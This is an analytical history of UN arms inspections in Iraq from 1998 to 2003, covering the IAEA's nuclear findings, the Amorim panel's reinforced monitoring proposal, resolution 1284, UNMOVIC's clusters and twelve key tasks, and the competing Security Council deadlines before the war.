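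When inspectors returned in November 2002, they faced the new question of whether Iraq had revived the programme or tried to. The IAEA called this the only current disarmament issue in the nuclear file. Over nearly four months, it inspected more than 1,600 buildings. ElBaradei reported in the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* that the agency had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revival. Inspectors had found nothing to suggest that Iraq wanted its imported aluminium tubes for anything but rockets. The documents describing a uranium deal with Niger were forgeries. Less than a third of the old centrifuge team still worked for the company that had succeeded it.

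ElBaradei did not consider the question settled. In the work programme of 19 March 2003, the IAEA gave Iraq two to three months to complete seven tasks:

- describe all technical work that might relate to nuclear weapons, uranium conversion or enrichment;
- open all documents on such activities, and allow forensic analysis of them;
- identify and locate the people the IAEA asked for, and let it interview them inside or outside Iraq;
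- describe how its industry had changed since 1998;
- explain its procurement attempts and the offers it had received;
- describe its procurement system since 1998;
- amend a recent decree banning the weapons, and pass laws to enforce the ban.

Only the demand for legislation clearly carried over from the old list. The Council had asked for precise tasks, but several were open-ended. Iraq could hand over many papers without knowing whether it had produced "all documents" that someone might connect with nuclear work. The IAEA would still have to judge when it had seen enough.

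The IAEA expected that two to three more months of inspections would allow it to give credible assurance that Iraq had not revived its nuclear programme, if Iraq kept cooperating and nothing unforeseen happened. Including the time already spent, inspectors would have had roughly six or seven months to cover a gap of almost four years. Some uncertainty would have remained, which the IAEA intended to manage through monitoring. Its inspectors had already left Iraq when it submitted this work programme.

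### The method or the subject?

The nuclear file was easier to settle partly because the IAEA did not have to rely on Iraq for the total amount of weapon-usable material. Iraq's own plants had produced no more than a few grams, as far as the agency could tell, and the rest was imported reactor fuel that the agency had been checking before the war. Nuclear work also leaves traces, and the IAEA's surveys of Iraq's rivers were sensitive enough to pick up radioactive substances from medical use. In December 2002 inspectors counted, weighed and tested the uranium they had left under seal, and found no discrepancies.

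Inspectors had more trouble with HMX, a powerful explosive that Iraq could have used in a nuclear weapon. Iraq said it had moved 32 tonnes of the 228 under seal in 1998 to other sites for civilian use. Inspectors verified the remaining 196 tonnes or so, followed the paperwork and found traces of HMX at the declared sites. But, as with the chemical and biological agents that Iraq said it had poured away, they had no reliable way to measure how much HMX Iraq had blown up.

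The method also mattered because the nuclear account did not balance exactly. Drawing on the IAEA's reports, Dolley calculated that more than three tons of natural uranium were unaccounted for. Under UNSCOM's approach, a gap like that might have become a priority issue. Amorim noted that UNSCOM had expected to account for the banned weapons first and had not designed its monitoring to search for them. The IAEA's monitoring plan did include such a search, and Amorim's panel later considered this approach for the other weapons.

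Anthrax or nerve agent would be harder to treat this way. The IAEA could treat the nuclear file as closed while assuming that Iraq had kept its drawings and even some natural uranium, because Iraq still needed an enrichment plant to turn the uranium into a bomb, and inspectors could look for one. An inspector who assumed that Iraq had kept its anthrax would be assuming that it still had the main ingredient of a weapon.

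## The Amorim panel and resolution 1284

In early 1999 a panel of experts considered whether inspectors could treat the missile, chemical and biological files much as the IAEA had treated the nuclear one. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, and the Security Council could not agree on how to get them back. On 30 January it took up a Canadian proposal and set up three panels: one on disarmament and monitoring, one on living conditions in Iraq, and one on stolen Kuwaiti property and people missing since the occupation. Amorim chaired all three.

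The disarmament panel had 20 members and met for eleven days in February and March. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, fourteen of them came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so most of the reviewers were judging their own organisations' work. Iraq supplied documents but took no formal part. The Council wanted to know how to re-establish effective inspections. Amorim asked the members a narrower question, whether inspectors could carry out the remaining disarmament tasks under a reinforced version of ongoing monitoring. In doing so, he accepted that tasks remained but dropped the assumption that Iraq had to complete them before long-term monitoring took over.

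### What the panel concluded

The panel's report, which Amorim sent to the Council on 27 March, credited UNSCOM with destroying, or confirming the destruction of, more than 88,000 chemical munitions, over 600 tonnes of chemical agent and about 4,000 tonnes of ingredients. The panel concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated", although important questions remained. This judgement was much firmer for missiles than for biological weapons, because UNSCOM had no biological total that it trusted and so could not tell whether most of the weapons were gone.

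The panel then considered whether more investigation would help. Its report mentions a possible "point of impasse" under the existing procedures, perhaps connected with diminishing returns in recent years. It does not explain the cause of the impasse, although the remedy depends on it. If the evidence no longer existed, new inspectors with new procedures would do little better than the old ones. If Iraq was withholding the evidence, the impasse might end as soon as Iraq decided to cooperate, and giving up would reward the obstruction. UNSCOM's experience supported both explanations, since Iraq had eventually produced good records on its R-400 bombs but might never be able to account for its missile guidance parts.

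The panel also adopted the IAEA's principle that how much uncertainty to accept is a policy judgement, and extended it to every weapons area. It acknowledged that full verification might be unattainable and left the policy judgement to the Council.

The panel did not try to agree on which open questions mattered most. UNSCOM had briefed the panel's members on its priority issues, chosen mainly by focusing on missing weapons, and the panel reproduced them without ranking or endorsing them. Amorim (1999), in *Personal remarks by the Chairman of the Iraqi panels*, told the Council that a consensus on the issues would have been very difficult to reach and would not have served the panel's purpose.

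In the same remarks he went further than the panel could, saying that the Council might never be completely certain that Iraq had "completed all actions", as paragraph 22 of resolution 687 required. He suggested that it look instead at paragraph 21, which allowed members to ease the ban on civilian sales to Iraq after reviewing the government's conduct. Members could allow for incomplete evidence when reviewing conduct, but not when deciding whether Iraq had completed every action.

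### How reinforced monitoring would work

UNSCOM had kept disarmament and monitoring apart, and its monitoring teams had tried to be as unobtrusive as possible. The panel proposed to merge the two jobs in a reinforced OMV system, which would work roughly as follows:

1. Inspectors would stop assuming that they knew Iraq's past almost completely. They would assume instead, as the IAEA already did, that Iraq could exploit any relevant material or technology it had kept or might obtain.
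2. They would re-establish baselines, using existing knowledge to set down what Iraq had acquired and achieved in each weapons area.
3. They would identify "critical milestones", the points at which they could detect a return to banned work.
4. They would adjust the frequency and intrusiveness of inspections to the risk, with more effort on biological and some chemical weapons and regular visits to military sites.
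5. They would pursue the old questions during the same inspections and interviews, and keep the right to investigate any part of the past programmes.

A baseline is less strict than a material balance because it can include a gap, provided that inspectors know about the gap and plan for it. For instance, if Iraq could not show what had happened to some chemical production equipment, inspectors could assume that it still had the equipment and watch for purchases of the ingredients needed to use it. The panel did not specify any milestones and acknowledged that its scheme needed more detail.

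The inspectors would have needed more staff, aircraft, regional bases, better laboratories and secure funding, but no new legal powers. The monitoring plans the Council approved in 1991 already allowed them to go anywhere, see any document and interview anyone, though UNSCOM had never fully used its plan.

The inspectors would also have needed to convince Iraq that they were not spies. The panel wanted intelligence to pass only from governments to inspectors. As Springer recounts, The Washington Post had reported on 2 March that American technicians had, without UNSCOM's knowledge, hidden antennas in its equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications. Iraq therefore had a reason to resist intrusive inspections even if it had no weapons to hide.

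### Fewer questions, lighter inspections

The panel saw an "inverse correlation" between how many of the open issues Iraq resolved and how intrusive the monitoring had to be, because resolving more of them would leave inspectors less to guard against.

Under UNSCOM's rule, a missing record could keep a file open and the sanctions in place, but under the panel's approach it would have led to more inspections. This would have suited a government that had destroyed both its weapons and its records, because it could offer inspectors access instead of proof, while a government with something to hide would have faced more inspectors each time it refused to answer.

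The panel did not say how much lighter inspections would become if Iraq accounted for its 550 missing mustard shells, for example, or who would decide. It also had nothing to offer on sanctions, which Iraq cared about far more. The panel admitted in its report that Iraq would not find the system enticing, since it would be "if anything, more intrusive than the one so far practiced", as Springer quotes it. Amorim told the Council that any inducement would have to come from elsewhere, and that it might lie in the links between the three panels' reports. The humanitarian panel had just reported that Iraq had gone from relative affluence to massive poverty.

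### Could monitoring find an old stock?

Milestones can reveal renewed activity, but a stock of shells from the 1980s needs no new ingredients or machinery. Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that restarting production takes five steps, and that inspectors have a 40 per cent chance of noticing each one. The chance that they notice at least one is:

1 − 0.6⁵ = 92 per cent

Now suppose that the old shells are in one of 5,000 buildings and that inspectors visit 500 of these a year at random. They have a 10 per cent chance of finding the shells in the first year, and less if Iraq moves them. The first calculation somewhat overstates the inspectors' chances because it treats the steps as independent, whereas a government that hides one step well will probably hide the others well too. Even so, monitoring is much better suited to catching a new programme than to finding an old stock.

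The panel answered that reinforced monitoring could "offset" the remaining uncertainties. It would include some searching, and regular visits to military sites might catch a unit moving or preparing old weapons. But the uncertainties could remain. The panel quoted a passage in which UNSCOM expected that it might have to monitor "under the shadow of Iraq possibly retaining prohibited materials". If Iraq had hidden weapons that were ready to fire, it could have used them without passing any milestone.

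The importance of this weakness depended partly on what Iraq was likely to have kept. Rolf Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM until 1997, said in March 2000 that he did not think Iraq had large quantities of weapons. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), Britain's official investigation of the war, quotes his explanation that Iraq was less interested in storing chemical and biological weapons than in being able to start production quickly when needed. If he was right, monitoring addressed the more likely danger, that Iraq would start producing weapons again.

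Biological weapons remained the hardest case. The panel noted that Iraq could make biological agents quickly and in volume with simple equipment, most of which also had civilian uses. Inspectors would have had few milestones to watch and little time to react, and Iraq's past biological program was also the one they knew least about.

### Eight months of bargaining

The two sides in the Council interpreted the panel's report differently. The US State Department welcomed its findings that disarmament issues remained and that monitoring had to be intrusive. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's ambassador, later said the panel had found that conditions existed for moving the whole disarmament file into monitoring. That overstated the panel's conclusion, which was that such a system was technically feasible if Iraq accepted it and gave inspectors full access.

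Britain and Russia put forward competing draft resolutions on 15 April, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *UN Disarmament Panel Makes Recommendations on Iraq* (1999). The British draft, which the Netherlands co-sponsored, would have kept sanctions until a new agency could certify that Iraq was essentially free of banned weapons. The Russian draft would have ended them as soon as reinforced monitoring was in place. Peter Burleigh of the US mission said that Washington wanted inspectors back but would not offer "inducements" for their return.

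Iraq had already rejected the panels' findings. In a memorandum of 8 April, it complained that the integrated approach used practically the same procedures as before "under a new label", and demanded an immediate and unconditional end to sanctions.

Suspension emerged as a compromise between the two drafts. The Iraq Inquiry found that in May the British foreign and defence secretaries proposed a possible suspension of export restrictions in return for cooperation and "substantial progress" towards compliance. They wanted to offer Iraq some prospect of relief without easing the sanctions too early to win its cooperation. They doubted that Iraq would accept at once but thought it might eventually acquiesce. The five permanent members then took over the negotiations, which annoyed some of the ten elected members.

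### From 60 days to 120

The outcome was *Resolution 1284 (1999)*, which the UN Security Council adopted on 17 December. It replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC and instructed the new body to run a reinforced monitoring system that would also "address unresolved disarmament issues".

Paragraph 7 gave UNMOVIC and the IAEA up to 60 days after both had started work in Iraq to draw up work programmes for the Council's approval. Each programme had to include the key remaining disarmament tasks, and what each task required of Iraq had to be "clearly defined and precise". This partly addressed two of Iraq's old complaints, that inspectors kept adding issues and would not say what would satisfy them, though Iraq had to let the inspectors in before it could see the list.

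Under paragraph 33, the next stage would begin once both bodies had reported that the reinforced monitoring system was fully operational. Iraq would then have to cooperate "in all respects" for 120 days, in particular by fulfilling the work programmes. Paragraph 34 required UNMOVIC's chairman to take account of "the progress made in completing the tasks" when he assessed that cooperation. If both bodies reported favourably, the Council intended to suspend the ban on Iraqi exports and on most civilian sales to Iraq for a renewable period of 120 days.

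The process would have been slow. If the work programmes took the full 60 days and monitoring became operational then, Iraq would have waited 180 days for a suspension that lasted only 120. Before any suspension, the Council also had to agree on financial controls to stop Iraq from buying banned items, and it had not yet designed them.

The Council kept the older route to ending the sanctions alongside suspension, reaffirming in paragraph 38 that resolution 687 still governed their permanent removal.

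| | Lifting under paragraph 22 of resolution 687 | Suspension under resolution 1284 |
|---|---|---|
| What Iraq had to do | Complete every required disarmament action | Cooperate in all respects for 120 days and make progress on key tasks |
| What would end | The ban on Iraqi exports | The ban on Iraqi exports and on most civilian sales to Iraq |
| For how long | Permanently | 120 days, renewable by the Council |
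| How sanctions could return | By a new Council decision | Automatically, on the fifth working day after an adverse report, unless the Council decided otherwise |

The automatic return of sanctions gave the Council a reason to accept weaker evidence for suspending them than for lifting them permanently. If hidden weapons were then discovered, a single report from either inspection body could bring back suspended sanctions, while reimposing lifted ones would require a new resolution, which Russia or China might veto.

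The voting rules made suspension much less attractive to Iraq. Any permanent member could veto the work programmes, the financial controls, the suspension itself or each renewal. It could also veto any attempt to stop a critical report from bringing sanctions back. The United States could therefore have prevented a suspension, or ended one after 120 days, whatever the inspectors reported. China had wanted renewal to be automatic as long as the reports remained positive.

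The Council adopted the panel's monitoring system but not its offer of lighter inspections in return for answers to old questions. Under resolution 1284, Iraq's answers would instead count towards relief from sanctions. The open questions thus again became part of the rule for closing the account, although the relief would be temporary and the threshold for it lower than before.

Ekéus found it "striking" that the resolution contained "nothing about investigation and elimination" of Iraq's weapons. He overstated this, since the resolution gave instructions on unresolved issues and key tasks, but he was right that the emphasis had changed. Peter van Walsum, the Dutch ambassador, also described a shift from active disarmament to monitoring, with the possibility of pursuing old issues. He called it "OMV-plus".

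### What counted as cooperation

Eleven members voted for the resolution and none against, but Russia, China, France and Malaysia abstained. Their objections are in the record of the debate, the UN Security Council's *4084th Meeting* (1999). Malaysia complained that the Council had refused to hear Iraq and had set no benchmark or timetable for finally lifting the sanctions. China doubted that Iraq would cooperate if it could see no end to them. France and Russia concentrated on what Iraq had to do to get the sanctions suspended.

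Both thought that progress on the key tasks should be enough for the Council to suspend the sanctions, and that it should lift them altogether once Iraq had completed the tasks. Burleigh set both thresholds higher. He said that if Iraq fulfilled the key tasks and met the resolution's other requirements, the Council could "decide whether to recognize that cooperation" by suspending the sanctions. The Council could consider lifting them only after Iraq had met all its obligations, of which the key tasks were only a subset. An American fact sheet, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999), likewise made any change in the sanctions depend on Iraq fulfilling the tasks.

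Suppose the Council had approved ten tasks, and after 120 days Iraq had completed six and was working openly on the other four. France and Russia would have had grounds to vote to suspend the sanctions, and the United States to refuse. If Iraq had then finished all ten, France and Russia would have wanted to lift the sanctions, while the United States would only then have begun to consider suspending them.

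Each side could find support in the text. The reference to "progress" in paragraph 34 supports the French and Russian reading, since it would be redundant if Iraq had to finish every task first. The requirement in paragraph 33 to cooperate in all respects, particularly in "fulfilling the work programmes", fits the American reading better. Lavrov claimed credit for removing the phrase "full cooperation" from an earlier draft. He objected to it because he blamed the air strikes of December 1998 on a finding that Iraq had not cooperated fully. The change seems to have gained him little, since cooperation "in all respects" means much the same thing.

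Van Walsum's interpretation lay in between. He accepted that Iraq could win a suspension "well before full compliance", but insisted that cooperation meant performance more than attitude. This would prevent Iraq from earning relief just by being courteous and giving inspectors access. It would also create difficulties for a government that was willing to help but no longer had the evidence, because it would struggle to show results.

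Britain had drafted the resolution, and its ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, told the Council that the criteria for suspension were clear. But in a March 2002 note for the prime minister's office, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, the Foreign Office acknowledged ambiguities. It said they were there "for a good reason", which was that the permanent members had been unable to agree. The note also described the offer as suspension in return for cooperation "including progress on key disarmament tasks", which is closer to the French reading than to the American one.

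The ambiguity allowed the Council to adopt a resolution without a veto, but it postponed the argument until inspectors had something to report. The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* pointed out at the time that the Council had left the meaning of both "key remaining disarmament tasks" and "cooperated in all respects" for later discussion. UNMOVIC's chairman would have had to write a report knowing that members disagreed about what it should establish.

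France argued that a unanimous vote would have made the resolution workable, and that a few changes to the wording could have secured one. Van Walsum disagreed, saying that the text had already moved much closer to the abstainers' position. He doubted that some of them would have voted for anything Baghdad disliked, and he saw no sign that Iraq would cooperate unless sanctions were lifted unconditionally. Iraq's April memorandum had demanded exactly that, which suggests that clearer wording alone would not have been enough to win its cooperation.

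### Why Iraq kept the inspectors out

Tariq Aziz rejected the resolution the next day. He called suspension "trickery" that imposed "complicated, long and vague conditions". He also objected that the Council had ignored the no-fly zones that American and British aircraft were enforcing over Iraq. According to the Foreign Office note, Iraq thought it could never meet resolution 687's requirements for lifting sanctions, and that resolution 1284 was so ambiguous that the United States could easily deny Iraq had cooperated adequately.

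These fears were reasonable. Burleigh had told the Council that there could be "no benefit of the doubt for Iraq", and that Washington considered compliance highly unlikely as long as Saddam Hussein remained in power. If Iraq expected the United States to block its reward, it had little reason to accept more intrusive inspections. But Iraq had also refused more generous terms in advance. When the panels reported in the spring, its ambassador said that Iraq could accept the lifting of sanctions, but not moving disarmament issues into monitoring.

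Iraq also had less to lose by refusing than the Council might have hoped. The resolution immediately removed the limit on how much oil Iraq could sell under the UN's oil-for-food programme, through which it bought food, medicine and other civilian goods, whether or not it admitted inspectors. There were good humanitarian reasons for this, but it gave Iraq one of the resolution's main economic benefits without Iraq doing anything about disarmament. The UN still controlled the revenue, but Iraq could choose its suppliers, and Blix later wrote that it used huge orders to reward or punish other governments. He also thought the sanctions had become less painful and were eroding.

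In *Developments at the UN*, a statement about his years as ambassador, Greenstock describes growing oil smuggling through Syria, Turkey and Jordan, and a Council largely tired of Iraq by 2000. UNMOVIC built up a team in New York but achieved little from there. The United States and Britain spent much of 2001 trying to replace the broad sanctions with a narrower list of controlled goods. Russia, which wanted the sanctions to end altogether, resisted the change until spring 2002.

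According to Greenstock, Russian and French diplomats were saying by late 2001 that the Iraqis expected the United States to attack them once it had finished in Afghanistan, and saw no point in responding to resolution 1284. Iraq changed its position only after President George W. Bush took the matter to the UN General Assembly on 12 September 2002, when American military preparations were already widely rumoured. It agreed to readmit the inspectors four days later.

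The timing suggests that Iraq readmitted inspectors because of the threat of war rather than the offer to suspend sanctions. The 120-day period never began, so the Council never had to decide what counted as cooperation.

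## UNMOVIC's 29 clusters, twelve tasks and the deadlines of March 2003

The 120-day period never began, but UNMOVIC did write the list of tasks that the Council would have used to judge Iraq's progress. Its staff compiled an internal paper on about 100 unresolved issues, sorted these into 29 clusters, and chose twelve key remaining disarmament tasks. They designed the list for the slow procedure that could lead to a suspension of sanctions. By the time the Council received it, on 17 March 2003, governments were arguing about whether to go to war within days, and several had proposed their own tests or timetables.

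### From a million entries to 29 clusters

Resolution 1284 told UNMOVIC to address the unresolved disarmament issues but did not name them. UNMOVIC reasoned that the Council must have meant the issues that existed once inspectors were back at work, which might differ from those listed in 1999. It started with UNSCOM's January report and the Amorim panel's report, then reviewed the records behind them. It added later material, including four years of overdue Iraqi declarations about monitored sites, information from suppliers, satellite images, intelligence and its own inspectors' findings. The database held about a million entries.

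The internal paper gave database references, some of them confidential, for every issue. The clusters were a shorter version without the most sensitive material. Blix announced them at a news conference on 5 March (UN News, 2003). Two days later, in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, Blix (2003) explained that he only had to give the Council the key tasks, but that UNMOVIC had declassified the complete list because several members wanted it.

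Five of the clusters cover missiles, six munitions and other means of delivery, seven chemical weapons and eleven biological weapons. UNSCOM had given the whole biological programme a single entry in January 1999 because it trusted so little of Iraq's account. UNMOVIC also thought much of the account still needed explaining, but it divided the programme into agents, such as anthrax and ricin, and activities, such as drying the agents into powder. Iraq could therefore work on one biological question without first rewriting its entire declaration.

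### What each cluster contained

Every cluster has four parts. The introduction and background describe the item, Iraq's statements about it and UNSCOM's findings. The assessment sets out what UNMOVIC considered unresolved, usually because convincing evidence was missing and in a few cases because the evidence contradicted Iraq. The last part lists actions Iraq could take.

Paragraph 7 of resolution 1284 required the tasks to be precise. UNMOVIC believed the Council wanted to protect Iraq against any "moving of the goalposts", in which inspectors would demand more evidence once Iraq had supplied what they first asked for. Iraq had complained of this since at least 1998. UNMOVIC's lists of actions were a real improvement. For example, they named two reports by the commander of Iraq's missile force that UNMOVIC knew existed, and gave the month or day he wrote each one.

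The protection was limited because UNMOVIC did not promise to close a cluster if Iraq completed all the actions listed for it. It offered the actions as ways "to help resolve the issue", and acknowledged that it could usually describe an issue precisely but that it was "often hard" to define exhaustively the ways to settle it. Blix added that UNMOVIC might still adjust the document in light of new information. Inspectors could hardly have agreed to accept a record before seeing it, since it might be false or incomplete. But this meant that Iraq could do everything on a list and still face another request.

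In many clusters, UNMOVIC also asked Iraq to present any remaining stock of an agent and to provide credible evidence of how much it had made. A government that had destroyed both the agent and the records could offer little except testimony. UNMOVIC made some allowance for this, writing that where an issue could not be resolved satisfactorily, reinforced monitoring might provide "compensation and confidence". It did not say which clusters it meant or how much monitoring would make up for a missing answer.

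### A minor cluster: wheat cover smut

UNMOVIC also applied this form to wheat cover smut, a cluster of little military importance. The fungus replaces the plant's seeds with black spores. In the cluster's introduction, UNMOVIC noted that the fungus is endemic in parts of northern Iraq and that farmers can limit it with resistant strains, fungicides and crop rotation. It added that an outbreak could still be very damaging for at least a season.

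According to the background section, Iraq said it began work on the fungus at the end of 1984, both to find protection against it and to investigate it as a weapon. Iraq said it planted a field of about 220 by 220 metres in the north in 1987 and harvested about five tonnes of wheat, some of it infected, the following year. It said that in 1989 it packed crushed wheat into one or two rocket warheads and found that the contents spread poorly. It also said it had tested the fungus as a carrier for aflatoxin, a poison that other fungi produce, but gave no results. By its account, it burned all the wheat in April or May 1991. UNSCOM had interviews that partly supported this account, but too few documents to confirm how much Iraq had grown, used or burned.

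UNMOVIC considered it plausible that Iraq had studied the fungus as an economic weapon. It could not see why Iraq had kept the infected wheat until 1991 if it had ended the project in 1989. Although quantities were missing, UNMOVIC judged the material balance to be "of little relevance", because the old spores might no longer be viable and Iraq could easily grow more within a normal harvest cycle. It was more concerned that somebody had approved and paid for the work separately from the main biological weapons team, and it did not know who.

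UNMOVIC then suggested that Iraq provide evidence of the quantities it had produced, consumed and destroyed, and explain, with documents, which organisations had run the work and where the money came from.

UNMOVIC asked about quantities even though it had just said they scarcely mattered, perhaps because it was following a standard form. The request about funding was more useful. UNMOVIC had noticed something similar with ricin, which Iraq began to study at the suggestion of a person in its Internal Security Service. Two small projects outside the main programme suggested that Iraq might have had others it had not declared, which no material balance would reveal.

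This cluster also shows why the Council could not sensibly have measured Iraq's progress by counting settled clusters. If Iraq had settled the ten least dangerous and left anthrax, VX and the Scuds open, it would have completed about a third of the list while removing very little of the danger. The Council would have had little reason to object if wheat cover smut were the only cluster left open.

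### Choosing by danger

UNMOVIC had 60 days to submit its work programme. Blix counted them from 27 January because his advance team had spent its first two months mostly setting up equipment, according to *UNSC ponders over new Blix report* (2003), an Agence France-Presse report in Dawn. That gave him until 27 March, but France and Germany asked him to submit the programme early, hoping to strengthen the case for inspections. The draft was 83 pages long, including a 12-page annex on what each task required of Iraq.

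Blix wrote that UNMOVIC had chosen the tasks mainly by "the level of danger or threat" that a weapon or other item would pose, "should it exist". The tasks were spread across the areas as follows.

| Area | Clusters | Key tasks | Subjects of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles, munitions and other means of delivery | 11 | 5 | Scuds and their special warheads; technology from the SA-2 anti-aircraft missile; other missiles beyond the permitted range; chemical and biological munitions; drones and spray devices |
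| Chemical weapons | 7 | 3 | VX; mustard agent; sarin |
| Biological weapons | 11 | 3 | Anthrax; botulinum toxin; undeclared agents, including smallpox |
| Activity since 1998 | None; UNMOVIC covered it separately | 1 | Any banned items or activities |

UNMOVIC shortened the list partly by merging clusters. For instance, it put the Scuds and their special warheads into one task, and most chemical and biological bombs, rockets and shells into another. It also seems to have left some subjects out. An Associated Press summary of the twelve tasks, reproduced in IslamWeb's *Blix Outlines Steps Iraq Must Take* (2003), does not mention wheat cover smut, ricin, or the nerve agents tabun and soman, which had clusters of their own.

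Where UNSCOM had started from missing weapons, UNMOVIC's criterion concentrates on the consequences if an item exists and gives much less weight to the chance that it does. A full estimate of the risk would need both:

expected harm = chance that the item exists × harm it would do if it existed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stock of smallpox virus would do 1,000 times as much harm as a stock of mustard shells but was 5,000 times less likely to exist. Its expected harm would be one-fifth that of the shells, but a ranking by danger alone would put smallpox far ahead. UNMOVIC's evidence on undeclared biological agents was thin. UNSCOM had found no substantial evidence of agents beyond those Iraq had admitted to. But there were signs that Iraq was interested in others, and it had not adequately accounted for growth media that it could have used to grow them.

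UNMOVIC had good reasons not to rank the items by likelihood. Governments disagreed bitterly about what Iraq still had, and such a ranking would have forced inspectors to take a position before they had finished looking. They could judge how dangerous anthrax was without knowing whether Iraq had any. Ranking by danger also makes sense if the Council might eventually have to accept an incomplete account, because it focuses inspectors on the gaps where a mistake would do the most harm.

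The weakness of the list of key tasks is that the most dangerous items may also be the hardest to account for. Anthrax was an obvious choice, but the anthrax that Iraq said it had dumped left inspectors little to measure. Quick answers on the minor clusters would have done little to help Iraq get sanctions suspended, because the Council was to judge progress on the key tasks. The trade magazine MEED remarked in *Blix lists disarmament tasks as US moves towards war* (2003) that the tasks now seemed "destined to warn invading troops" of the threats they might face. Because the list covered the worst weapons Iraq might have, it could serve that purpose whether or not Iraq had them.

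UNMOVIC planned to pursue the twelve tasks "simultaneously and with the same priority". But according to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix had said shortly before he released the clusters that it would make sense to identify some priorities among them, and had suggested VX, anthrax and Scud missiles.

### Four years with nothing to balance

The twelfth task covered the period after inspectors left in 1998. It differed in form from the others because Iraq had declared no banned activity for those years, so inspectors had no figures to check. UNMOVIC compared its position with that of the inspectors in 1991, who had to look for nuclear and biological weapons programmes without a declaration because Iraq denied having any.

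UNMOVIC had received many allegations about these years. Several governments told it that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile factories, usually sets of three large lorries. One would carry the fermenters, another the tanks for mixing and preparation, and the third the equipment to process and store the product. UNMOVIC described the reports as reasonably consistent, but it had no direct access to the original sources and so had little means of telling whether their accounts were independent. Consistent reports are much weaker evidence if they share a source.

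Inspectors could not easily disprove such a story either. Thousands of lorries in Iraq could have carried the equipment, and Iraq could have dismantled a mobile factory and used its parts for something innocent. UNMOVIC proposed movable checkpoints, with helicopters and drones watching the surrounding traffic, and random searches of freight trains. It had also received reports of underground factories all over the country, including one at a Baghdad hospital. Inspectors had searched the places they could identify, sometimes with ground-penetrating radar, and had found nothing of special interest.

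Missiles were the exception, because Iraq had declared a new one, the Al Samoud 2. Iraq maintained that the missile was legal, although it had flown as far as 183 kilometres in tests and the limit was 150. An international panel of experts calculated that the deployed version could exceed the limit, and UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles. Iraq began on 1 March and had destroyed 34 by 7 March. Inspectors could settle this question with calculations and a count because they had the missiles to examine.

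For everything else, UNMOVIC tried to trace the people involved and the purchases made. Iraq had named fewer than 132 specialists from its chemical weapons programme, while UNMOVIC's records listed more than 325 from the main production site alone. Iraq had also failed to identify the supplier properly in about 40 biological cases, 70 chemical cases and almost 500 missile cases, often saying only that an obviously foreign item came from the "local market".

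UNMOVIC suggested that Iraq could supply:

- the names of everyone who had worked on the banned programmes, with their employment records since 1998;
- private interviews with the people UNMOVIC chose;
- full details of suppliers and middlemen;
- help in setting up the traffic checks;
- evidence of what its drones were for, and of where it had bought their parts.

A secret programme needs experienced staff and equipment. If inspectors could establish where the old specialists now worked and who had sold Iraq each important machine, Iraq would be less able to hide such a programme. This approach was closer to the IAEA's search for a coherent picture than to a material balance. UNMOVIC conceded that the information might "not result in full certainty", but expected it to raise confidence that Iraq had left no significant gaps.

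Iraq could never have finished this task by reaching a set total. If it had acquired no banned items since 1998, it had none to present. It could only keep supplying names, records and access until the Council decided it had seen enough, and neither UNMOVIC nor the Council had settled when that would be.

### The rival deadlines

In late February, before UNMOVIC's list was ready, governments had begun proposing ways to decide the matter. The main proposals differed greatly in how much Iraq had to do and how long it would have to do it.

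| Proposal | What Iraq had to do | When | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany and Russia, 24 February | Complete precisely defined tasks, in order of priority | An assessment 120 days after the Council approved the work programme | The Council, using inspectors' reports |
| A compromise timetable, apparently Canadian, late February | Comply substantially | A final report from the inspectors on 28 March | Inspectors, with ministers meeting in the Council on 31 March |
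| United States, Britain and Spain, 7 March | Cooperate fully and hand over all banned items | 17 March | The Council, with failure as the default |
| Britain, 12 March | Pass six tests | Within days | The Council |
| Chile, 14 March | Meet five conditions | About three weeks | The Council |
| UNMOVIC, 17 March | Make progress on twelve tasks | No date; Blix estimated months | The Council |

France, Germany and Russia stayed closest to resolution 1284. In their memorandum, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, they argued that a clear set of tasks would oblige Iraq to cooperate more actively and help the Council assess that cooperation. If the Council had approved the programme on 27 March, the inspectors' assessment would have been due on 25 July. According to ReliefWeb, the three governments also maintained that the conditions for using force did not exist, because nobody had shown that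 Iraq still had banned weapons.

The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a much earlier decision. Under their revised draft resolution, Iraq would have missed its final opportunity unless the Council concluded by 17 March that it had shown "full, unconditional, immediate and active cooperation" (ReliefWeb's *UK proposes 17 March deadline for Iraq to comply with UN disarmament* summarises the text). On the day the sponsors introduced the draft, ten days before that deadline, Blix told the Council that Iraq had been active, even "proactive", since the end of January, but that initiatives three or four months after resolution 1441 could not count as "immediate" cooperation. Iraq had therefore already failed to meet the draft's standard, unless members measured immediacy from the new resolution.

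The apparently Canadian timetable published in Disarmament Diplomacy would have given the inspectors the most difficult role. They would have reported on 7, 14, 21 and 28 March. If they found substantial compliance, reinforced monitoring would follow. If they found continued evasion, governments could use "all necessary means" to disarm Iraq. Blix would in effect have had to choose between monitoring and war, although most of his findings, including those on anthrax, fell somewhere between compliance and evasion.

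Britain tried to win over undecided members with six tests that made the demand for cooperation more specific. The tests were meant to show whether Saddam Hussein had decided to disarm, and Iraq could have passed them without completing its disarmament. Saddam would have had to admit on television that Iraq had hidden weapons in the past, and renounce them. Iraq would also have had to let at least 30 scientists give interviews abroad, finish destroying the Al Samoud 2 missiles, account for its anthrax and its drones, and surrender the alleged mobile laboratories.

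The speech, the interviews and the continued destruction of the missiles were reasonable tests of willingness, because Iraq could have done all three by deciding to. But it could not surrender laboratories that it did not have, and it could account for its anthrax only if good evidence had survived. A sincere decision to disarm would therefore not have been enough to pass all six tests.

Chile's proposal would have given Iraq more time to meet a similar set of conditions. The United States dismissed it on the day President Ricardo Lagos announced it.

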